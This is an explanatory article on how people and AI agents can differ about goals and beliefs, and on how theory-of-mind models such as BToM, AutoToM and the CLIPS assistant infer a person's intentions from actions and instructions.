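# Goal and perception mismatches between people and AI agents, and how theory-of-mind models address them

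## How a person and an AI agent can differ about goals and about the world

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on a person's behalf or beside them. Some agents have bodies, like household robots, and others are only software, like an assistant that keeps someone's calendar. Both kinds can misunderstand a person because people seldom say in full what they want, and because the person and the agent have seen different things. One way researchers handle these misunderstandings, borrowed from psychology, is to give the agent an explicit model of the person's goals and beliefs, so that it can notice where the person's beliefs differ from its own.

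In this literature, a goal is a state of affairs that someone is trying to bring about. A belief is whatever someone takes to be true, with more or less confidence, and it may be false. Beliefs come from perception, which covers what a person has seen, heard or read and what a machine's sensors and data feeds have recorded. An AI agent's goal is the result its program works towards, and its belief is its stored estimate of the state of the world. Using these terms does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

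### Four differences

The simplest failure is when an agent misunderstands the person's goal. For example, someone asks a calendar assistant to clear Thursday afternoon, meaning only the work calls, and the assistant also cancels a dentist appointment. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an assistant as its running example. The user wants a busy week organised, and the assistant has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints and notice when priorities change.

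The person can also be wrong about the world. For example, a driver may head for the bridge she crosses every morning, unaware that it closed an hour ago. Her navigation app has the correct destination and the closure notice, but the route she has chosen will not get her there.

A person can also be wrong about the agent. Suppose a man tells his phone to remind him about milk when he reaches the shop, forgetting that he has switched off its access to his location. He then relies on a reminder that will never come. The human's model of the agent is what the person believes it knows, can do and will do. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) uses invented stories about future products to illustrate the trouble that starts when people misjudge an AI's abilities. An agent's speech and appearance contribute to such errors. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind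 in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) review literature reporting that people see robots with human speech patterns as more human, and robots that look human as more intelligent.

Lastly, the agent can be wrong about the world. For example, a travel assistant might book the 9:40 train using a timetable that the railway has since changed.

The cancelled dentist example shows a goal mismatch, a difference between what a person wants and what the agent thinks they want. The bridge, milk and train examples show perception mismatches, in which the person and the agent have observed different things and so hold different beliefs about the world or about each other.

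In practice, these categories overlap. If the navigation app ignores the possibility that the driver missed the closure, her route looks like evidence that she is going somewhere else today, so her mistake about the bridge leads the app to mistake her goal. An agent also can't check its own beliefs directly against the facts, only against evidence. When the driver turns towards a bridge that the app lists as closed, she may have missed the notice, or the bridge may have reopened and the app's data may be stale. The app can't distinguish these cases from her turn alone.

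An agent can also misread mental states other than goals and beliefs. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) brainstormed 127 rough scenarios of everyday AI products misjudging their users. They worked from a list of seven kinds of mental state that includes emotions and non-literal speech such as sarcasm.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and the attributions yield predictions.

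Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to get at bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

Premack and Woodruff took this to suggest that Sarah attributed to the actor a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. They conceded that the experiment alone could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They called the latter "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", in which the observer attributes a goal to the other but infers nothing about what the other knows.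 Much software for inferring goals is similarly limited, because it infers what a person wants while tacitly assuming that the person knows everything the software knows.

The false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983, checks whether an observer tracks what another person believes or only what is true. Children aged three to nine followed two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and left, and the object was moved while he was away. The children then had to point to where he would look when he came back. The correct answer was the old place, where he still believed the object to be, but a child who tracked only the facts would point to the new one. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reprints, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the old place in both sketches, compared with 57% of four- to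 six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

As the sketches continued, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Children who had answered the first question correctly also recognized, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. Similarly, an honest person with a false belief will direct a machine to the wrong cupboard, and a machine that follows the directions literally won't find the object.

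Passing or failing the test is imperfect evidence of whether a child understands false belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that even a child who fully understands it still has to follow two characters through a story, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember where the object was before and where it is now. Wimmer and Perner had checked whether children remembered the original place, and only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who erred had forgotten it. Forgetting therefore explains a minority of the failures, but the other demands may still contribute. The developmental pattern is robust. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still dispute whether infants or apes understand false beliefs.

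Attributions can also nest. Second-order theory of mind is a model of what someone believes about another's beliefs, such as what a person thinks the agent knows.

### Describing someone who acts on a belief

Building any of this into a machine requires a formal description of how people act. The standard starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number for how good each action is in each state. An action's effects may be uncertain, but the actor always knows the present state, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

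In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the actor receives observations that depend on the state, often unreliably, instead of seeing the state itself. It uses them to maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three and tries to move east. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. If the robot doesn't see the goal after one attempt, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is fairly confident that it is at the eastern end even though it has seen only identical squares.

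The same framework can describe a person, whose belief state may be badly wrong. If the person plans sensibly given what they believe, an observer can work backwards from their actions to infer which goals and beliefs would make those actions sensible. Researchers call this inverse planning.

People make mistakes, so the models usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Commonly, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the value the person expects from the action and α sets how reliably they pick the best one. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α approaches infinity the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1. If the right cupboard is worth one unit more than the wrong one, a person who opens the right one 90% of the time has an α of about 2.2.

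This assumption is convenient but vulnerable, because it treats mistakes as random slips when many are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still get wrong what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the formula is only one plausible account of noisy choice, and calls for richer models of people's limits. The assumption also fails for someone who is still learning a task, since their early choices may be far from the best ones for their own goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a learner, and proves guarantees under some conditions and impossibility under others.

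### A worked example: two cupboards

Tea used to be in the left cupboard and coffee in the right, but someone swapped them. A household agent knows about the swap and estimates an 80% chance that the person it is helping does not. The person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and 90% of the time, people open the cupboard they believe holds the drink they want. The person opens the left cupboard, and the agent has to infer which drink they want.

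One agent might assume the person knows about the swap, and so knows that the left cupboard now holds coffee. A person who wanted coffee would then open that cupboard with probability 0.9, and a person who wanted tea would open it by mistake with probability 0.1. Both drinks were equally likely beforehand, so when the person opens the left cupboard, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the person wanting coffee.

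An agent that models the person's belief has four cases to weigh.

| The person wants | Missed the swap? | Probability beforehand | Chance of opening the left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Yes | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Tea | No | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coffee | Yes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Coffee | No | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.50, and the tea cases account for 0.37 of that, so the probability of tea is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. The two agents reached opposite conclusions from seeing the same hand on the same door.

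If m is the probability that the person missed the swap, the probability of tea is 0.1 + 0.8m, so the inference reverses once m exceeds one half. The agent that assumes full knowledge in effect sets m to zero. It gives its conclusion a probability of 0.9, compared with the other agent's 0.74, so a developer who compared the agents by confidence alone would pick the wrong one.

Seeing the person open the door does not change the probability that they missed the swap. Adding the two "missed" rows and dividing by the total still gives 0.8. The action suggests either that the person wants tea and missed the swap or that they want coffee and saw it, but it does not show which. If the agent also knows that this person drinks tea nine times out of ten, the same action raises the probability that they missed the swap to about 0.95. For this reason, researchers try to infer desires, beliefs and percepts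 jointly.

Evans and colleagues give a similar example on a street map. A person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe, and a nearby noodle shop happens to be closed. The person may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or may simply have chosen badly. One walk is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, and the model returns several, as did the people whom Evans and colleagues asked to explain such walks.

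### Five things an agent can do

An agent that notices a probable difference can ask "Tea or coffee?", which resolves the goal but interrupts the person. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a POMDP needs no special category for questions, because asking is an ordinary action that takes time and provides information. If fetching the wrong drink carries a penalty of 1, the agent that models beliefs expects to lose 0.26 by fetching tea unasked, so it should ask whenever the penalty for a question is smaller than that. The agent that assumes full knowledge expects to lose only 0.10 by fetching coffee. If the penalty for a question is 0.15, this agent fetches coffee without asking and is wrong 74% of the time.

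The agent can inform the person by saying, "The tea is in the right-hand cupboard now." This corrects the person's belief, so they will be able to find the tea themselves tomorrow. But it assumes that the agent is right, and if the agent's data are out of date, it will pass its error on to the person.

When the person is wrong about the agent, the natural remedy is for the agent to explain its behaviour. A robot that reaches past the person to the right-hand door looks broken to someone who missed the swap. One established method, model reconciliation, computes the explanation from the differences between the person's model of the task and the agent's, so the agent mentions the swap and leaves out what the person already knows.

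The agent can compensate for the mistake, in this case by handing over the tea without comment. This is quick and works even when the person has no time to listen. But the person still holds the false belief and will open the wrong cupboard again when the agent is away.

The agent can also change the surroundings. It can swap the tins back, which makes the person's old belief true, or label the doors, which makes the right belief easy to form. But other people use the kitchen too, and whoever first swapped the tins may have had a reason.

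### What counts as theory of mind in a machine

Researchers disagree about what it would take for a machine to have theory of mind, and much of the disagreement concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace the disagreement to two different questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people about what others think, and whether it uses the same kind of computation to reach them. They illustrate the difference with a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal recognises its own reflection, without recognising itself.

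GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. Small changes to the stories, such as a different material for a container, then caused models to fail. Sceptics took these failures as proof of shallow pattern-matching, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that many came from a poor grasp of the physical world, such as what a transparent bag lets one see, rather than an inability to represent beliefs. Bloom and German criticised the children's version of the test for measuring several things at once, and the same criticism applies here. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) nonetheless finds most authors sceptical. Mirsky and colleagues (November 2026) credit language models with real successes on such tasks but note that performance still depends on how the tester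 words them.

Another criticism is that the tests measure whether a model can predict what someone will think or do, when an assistant also has to adapt its own behaviour accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this distinction, calling the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. For example, a model may correctly predict that a person will look in the left cupboard but fail to use that prediction to help them.

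Wang and colleagues describe critics who reject the idea that minds infer the contents of other minds. These critics hold that people mostly understand each other through direct perception and interaction, without needing to represent anyone's beliefs. Van der Meulen and colleagues take the milder view that people rely on habits and scripts by default and reason about others' thoughts only when something goes wrong. They recommend that AI systems do the same. They also cite a program for the negotiation game Coloured Trails that learned from records of human play and did about as well as one with an explicit model of its opponent, so good behaviour does not prove that an agent is modelling the other party.

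An explicit model is useful in practice because people can inspect it. Mirsky and colleagues propose using a language model to suggest what a person might want or believe, and a separate structured record to store each suggestion with its evidence and uncertainty. If such an agent brings the wrong drink, its developers can check the record to see whether it misjudged what the person wanted or what the person believed was in the cupboard.

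## The food-truck experiment: inferring what someone wants and has seen

The calculation with the two cupboards used a goal and a belief together to explain one movement. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether people read each other this way, using short animations of a student looking for lunch. The observers were human, and the group used a computer model to try to predict their judgements. No AI agent took part in the experiment.

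The group's earlier model inferred only goals. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) treated goal inference as Bayesian inverse planning and used an MDP, so the character always knew the whole scene. The food-truck work gave the character a limited view and a belief that could be false. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) first reported this work, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gave the full account, with a second experiment.

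### The student and the three trucks

The campus is a small grid seen from above. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit, but the campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. On this day, the Korean truck is in the near spot, in the southwest corner, where the student can see it as he leaves his office. The Lebanese truck is in the far spot, in the northeast corner, where a building hides it from him.

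He walks past the Korean truck and round the building. When the far spot comes into view, he pauses and goes back to the Korean truck.

People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he set out expecting to find the Mexican truck behind the building. So they attribute to him a desire for something that isn't in the scene and a false belief about where it was. An observer who assumed that people simply head for what they want could not reach either conclusion.

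### From what he sees to where he walks

The model, which its makers call BToM (Bayesian theory of mind), describes the student as a POMDP with three parts.

The first part covers perception. From any square, the student sees in all directions, except where buildings block the view. The 2011 version also allows a small chance that he fails to notice something in plain view.

The second part updates his belief. He starts with a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. With each new view, he multiplies that probability by how likely the view would be under that arrangement. Once he has seen the Korean truck in the near spot, the far spot could still hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He learns which when he first sees the far spot.

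The third part determines how he moves, given his beliefs and desires. Eating at each truck has some value to him, and each step subtracts a little from that value. He therefore weighs a guaranteed lunch nearby against a longer walk that may lead to a better one. He chooses noisily, by the same exponential rule as before.

Bayes' rule then runs all this backwards. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the observer's conclusion as

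P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation)

The first three factors on the right represent planning, belief updating and perception, and the last represents what the observer thought likely beforehand. For a whole path, the model repeats the calculation at every step, carrying the updated belief forward.

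### One path, worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how the turn-back path points to one explanation. Suppose the student is standing at the Korean truck. He can see the far spot from a corner six steps away, and the spot itself is four steps past the corner. Each step subtracts 1 from his total. His first choice of truck is worth 60 to him, his second 40 and his third 20. Before he set out, he thought there was an 80% chance that one particular truck was in the far spot, a 10% chance that the other truck was there and a 10% chance that the spot was empty.

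A student ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and is 80% sure he will find the Mexican one if he walks on. Eating at the Korean truck now is worth 40. If he walks on and is right, he gets 60 minus 1 for each of ten steps, or 50. If he is wrong, he returns to the Korean truck after twelve extra steps and gets 28. Walking on is worth an average of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 28 = 45.6, which is more than 40. With α, the reliability of his choices, set at 0.25, he walks on 80% of the time. If he has the same tastes but expects the Lebanese truck, walking on is worth only 30.2, and he does it 8% of the time.

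The table does this for three rankings and two expectations, all six equally likely at the start.

| Ranking of the trucks | Expected in the far spot | Chance he walks past the Korean truck | Chance he turns back from the Lebanese truck | Probability after the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
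| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Mexican | 0.08 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | Lebanese | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Mexican | 0.05 | over 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.05 | over 0.99 | 0.05 |

After he passes the Korean truck but before he reaches the corner, Mexican and Lebanese each have a 47% probability of being his favourite. Turning back rules out Lebanese. The probability that he likes Mexican best rises to 90%, and the probability that he expected to find it rises to 87%.

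The same path can result from a strong desire or a confident belief. With these distances, a student who would settle for Korean over Lebanese should walk on if the probability he assigns to the Mexican truck being there exceeds 12 / (M − K + 2), where M and K are what the Mexican and Korean trucks are worth to him. If M is 60 and K is 40, he must be at least 55% sure. If M is 100, about 19% is enough. Baker and colleagues (2011) give a similar example, in which Harold walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try.

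### How well the model predicted people's judgements

For the first experiment, the researchers created 78 valid scenarios by varying the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. Seventeen volunteers from the university's pool watched animations of these scenarios, with shading over whatever the student could not see. After each animation, they rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the far spot. The researchers excluded one participant from the analysis for misunderstanding the instructions.

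The second experiment replaced the trucks with carts that the participants could not see. They knew that the student liked the Afghani cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, that either of the first two might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best one open. They had to work out which cart was where from his path alone. Suppose he looks at the north spot, walks to the west one, then comes back and eats at the north. The north cart must be Burmese and the west one Afghani but closed. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to look for the Afghani cart in the east. The experiment had 19 scenarios and 176 participants, recruited online.

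Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that walking takes him no effort. MotionHeuristic maps features of the movement, such as heading towards a truck, directly onto ratings, without representing mental states. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement up to scale and 0 is none.

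| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Initial beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief fails because a student who knows that the Mexican truck is absent will never walk anywhere to look for it, so his path doesn't show how much he likes it. NoCost fails because walking past a nearby lunch is only revealing if the detour takes effort. The 2011 paper also tested a variant in which the student never updates his belief on seeing the far spot, which scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

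MotionHeuristic predicted belief ratings about as well as BToM did, but five of its ten weights had been fitted to those ratings. Its predictions also fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each. For the second experiment, it needed 48 new weights and still did much worse than BToM. BToM kept the same structure, with a refitted noise setting.

BToM's 0.91 correlation for desires comes from distinguishing seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns", rather than individual scenarios within a type. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, the model also captured some of the variation within types, with a partial correlation of 0.28. Beliefs are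 harder to infer from actions than desires are. Reaching for a glass shows that someone wants it, but no movement shows as plainly what she thinks is in it.

The analysis also left out five of the 78 scenarios. In these five, the student takes the long way round the building even though the other way is shorter whatever he wants or believes. The model therefore cannot explain his path sensibly, though real people often take such routes. The 2011 paper kept such paths in, and they produced most of its largest errors.

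### Agreement with observers is not accuracy

These correlations measure resemblance to human judgements, not whether anyone was right about the student. The researchers drew his paths, so there is no fact about which truck he preferred. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) reused the animations in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. They accept that such questions have no correct answer to score against, so they also measure only resemblance to human judgements.

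This matters for an assistant because the model and the observers can agree and both be wrong. If a real student walked round the building to make a phone call and then bought Korean food, both might well conclude that he had wanted Mexican. Baker and colleagues raise a similar worry. They think people may plan quite efficiently when walking to food, so the assumption of rationality is roughly true there. But observers may also assume rationality where people plan badly, and a model that matches the observers would then share their error. The model also assumes that the student knows perfectly how his own movements work, which is not true of pilots who misjudge the physics of a lunar lander.

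### Letting language models write the hypotheses

The main practical drawback of BToM is that someone has to write down in advance everything the person might want or believe. The 2011 version allowed seven values for each truck, from −20 to 100. That makes 343 combinations for three trucks and 2,401 for four, before counting beliefs, and the program has to compute a plan for each. In the second experiment, three carts, two of which might be closed, gave 24 possible worlds. Solving POMDPs exactly is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues point to approximate solvers that handle millions of states, and they do not claim that people enumerate every combination. Even with faster solvers, someone still has to write the list of hypotheses by hand for each new setting.

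*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the hand-built world but lets people ask about beliefs in ordinary English. Its system, LaBToM, is built around a maze puzzle in which a player looks for keys hidden in boxes to reach one of four gems. A small language model translates a sentence such as "the player believes box 3 may contain a red key" into a logical formula about probabilities. In the fitted version, "may" requires the player to give the claim a probability of at least 30%, "believes" on its own requires 75%, and "must" requires 95%. The system then uses inverse planning on the player's moves to estimate how plausible the formula is.

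Participants wrote the sentences, and two other groups, totalling 198 people before exclusions, rated them. LaBToM's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.76. The best set-up of GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, reached 0.52 even with sample ratings in its prompt. A version of LaBToM that assumed the player knew where the keys were had a correlation of 0.10. TrueBelief failed in the same way in a simpler setting. The number of possible beliefs is still a problem because it grows quickly with the number of states. LaBToM builds each belief by spreading three equal portions of probability over the possible states, which gives 10 beliefs for three states, 220 for ten and 171,700 for a hundred. The sentences in this experiment describe a player from the outside, and working out what a person's own instruction means is a separate problem.

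The 2025 paper by Ying and colleagues automates writing the model. Their system, LIRAS, gives a language model that can read images the same instructions and pictures that human participants saw. The language model writes a small program describing the scene, the possible actions, and what the character might want and believe, and a conventional inverse-planning engine does the inference. On the original food-truck animations, LIRAS correlated with human ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, roughly matching the hand-written model on beliefs but falling short of it on desires. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 0.52 and 0.45 respectively when it answered directly.

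The most informative test removed the engine and had the same language model write the program and then answer the questions itself. The correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19, so the model could evidently write down the hypotheses but not weigh them. LIRAS is also limited in that it reads a picture one grid square at a time, needs the rules of the scene spelled out, and regenerates its program until one runs.

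*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the language model do the weighing too. The language model proposes a few candidate goals or beliefs and estimates each probability separately, such as how likely an action is given one goal and one belief. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the estimates. AutoToM also decides which mental states to include. It starts with as few as possible and adds another, or looks further back in the story, only if the answer remains uncertain, with a penalty for each addition. In one test story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. AutoToM's first, minimal model gave oat and almond equal probability as the milk she thinks she is pouring. The enlarged model gave 90% to oat, the correct answer.

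AutoToM's correlations on the food trucks were 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. Zhang and colleagues also reran the 2009 goal task, where the character can see everything. AutoToM scored 0.93 on that task, and two reasoning models without its explicit structure scored slightly higher, at 0.95 and 0.97. The structure helped only when the character's view was partial. These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so later ones may have closed some of the gap.

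The results also depend on accurate descriptions of the scene. Zhang and colleagues supplied captions for the animation frames. In the LIRAS experiments, AutoToM was tested on pictures with captions written by a language model, which were so often wrong that the reasoning based on them was unreliable.

Some tests do have right answers, because they use simulated characters whose goals and beliefs are on record. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about people searching a simulated apartment. Their system uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under each combination of goal and belief. To specialise a very large model with little compute, they train a small one on household behaviour and multiply the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the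 small model's probabilities after training to those before. The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 93.0% for people. AutoToM, using GPT-4o with no such training, got 83.0%.

AutoToM has also guided a simulated household helper, which watches a resident lay a table or put away groceries, infers the goal and joins in. Over 20 episodes, its help made the resident 27.7% faster. With goals inferred by GPT-4o alone, the speedup was 6.8%, barely more than the 6.3% from goals picked at random. Random goals also slowed the resident down in half the episodes. The trials measured only time saved, so they don't show whether the helper would notice a resident looking for the plates in the wrong cupboard.

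## The CLIPS assistant: working out what an ambiguous instruction meant

The household helper in the AutoToM trials had only the resident's movements to go on, but people also talk to a helper, usually in as few words as they can. When someone with her arms full says "Can you hold that door?", she means the door she is walking towards, not the one she has just passed, although her words could refer to either. Linguists use the term pragmatic interpretation for working out what words mean from the speaker's situation and purpose. A helper that relies on the words alone may hold the wrong door, which is a goal mismatch.

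*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), an assistant for such requests. CLIPS infers a person's goal from her words and movements together, using the same kind of inverse planning as the food-truck model, and then acts to help her.

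### A game in which only one player knows the goal

CLIPS treats helping as an assistance game. Two groups introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016 under other names, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, recount. A person and an agent act in the same world and share one reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. Both try to maximise the expected value of

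Σ γ^(t−1) R(state, person's action, agent's action; θ)

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that brings coffee to someone who wants tea scores badly even if her words fitted coffee. It therefore gains by finding out what she wants, and gains nothing by persuading her that the coffee was a good choice.

Computing the best pair of strategies for the two players is intractable in general, so the usual shortcut is to fix a model of how the person behaves. The agent's problem then becomes a POMDP in which the person's goal is the hidden part of the state. How well the agent helps real people depends heavily on how good the model of their behavior is.

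### A planner who says part of the plan aloud

The main test of CLIPS used a two-player version of the gem puzzle from the LaBToM study. A person wants one of four gems, and a robot can fetch keys and unlock doors for her but cannot pick up gems. Each key opens one door of the same colour and then disappears.

CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both players. She works out a joint plan for reaching her gem, carries out her own part, favoring better actions but sometimes choosing worse ones, and expects the robot to do the rest. At any step she may say some of the plan aloud. With this assumption, the program doesn't have to model what she thinks the robot thinks she wants, and so on without end. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had already used a joint plan to model an outside observer watching such a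 team, and the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96. They concede that the assumption is odd, since two players who shared a plan would have no reason to talk about it.

For each possible gem, the program simulates the joint plan and keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It combines up to three of these actions into every short command the person might have had in mind. A language model, prompted with 18 examples of commands and matching sentences, then estimates the probability of the person's exact words given each command, but doesn't have to infer what she wants. The program averages these probabilities over the commands that the plan could have produced.

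The words and the movements then enter one formula:

P(goal, plan | words, moves) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's moves | plan)

The formula leaves out the robot's own moves because a robot that had stood still so far would otherwise treat that as evidence that the person wanted something she could get alone.

### Which red door?

In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. CLIPS assigns the blue gem a higher probability of being the person's goal than the green one. The figures below are invented, but blue is still more likely in them.

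| Gem | Probability beforehand | Chance of these words | Chance of these moves | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

CLIPS drops any goal whose probability is below 2%, which leaves blue and green at two to one. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the blue gem takes 10 steps to reach through Door 2, and losing the green gem counts as 50 steps. Through Door 3, blue takes 14 steps and green takes 12. Door 2 then has an expected cost of (2 × 10 + 50) / 3 = 23.3, and Door 3 has one of (2 × 14 + 12) / 3 = 13.3. The robot opens Door 3, as CLIPS did in the actual puzzle. With these numbers, Door 2 would be better only if the probability of blue exceeded about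 90%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried an assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursues it. It opened Door 2 in 66% of runs. This assistant infers the goal exactly as well as CLIPS does, but it still risks stranding the person because it doesn't account for what happens if its guess is wrong.

In other puzzles, the person's request is incomplete. In one, she asks for a single red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

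### How CLIPS compared with other assistants and with people

There were 30 maze puzzles and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with six to twelve possible goals per scene. In a typical household problem, the person lays three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

Two of the rival assistants were simplified versions of CLIPS, one using only the person's words and the other only the person's moves. Literal assistants considered what the words could mean in the current scene but ignored the person's goal. One chose the most efficient matching object, and another chose a matching object at random. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that accepts images, received the rules and a picture of the maze. A hundred people judged the same puzzles, 15 each.

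The table gives the maze results. Precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that were chosen. The last column gives the correlation with the average human choice of help.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
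| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Literal, random | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.11 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

Unlike the food-truck animations, these puzzles have right answers, and CLIPS found them more often than the average rater did. No method could give the true goal a probability of 1 in every puzzle, because some puzzles leave several gems equally plausible. In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from moves alone. The other assistants' plans were 30% to 48% longer than CLIPS's.

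The words of the instruction mattered most at the start. In the runs above, the assistants stopped updating their estimates once they had the instruction. When they kept watching and updating, the moves-only assistant's precision in the maze rose to 0.88, and its plans in VirtualHome were only 3% longer than those of the original CLIPS.

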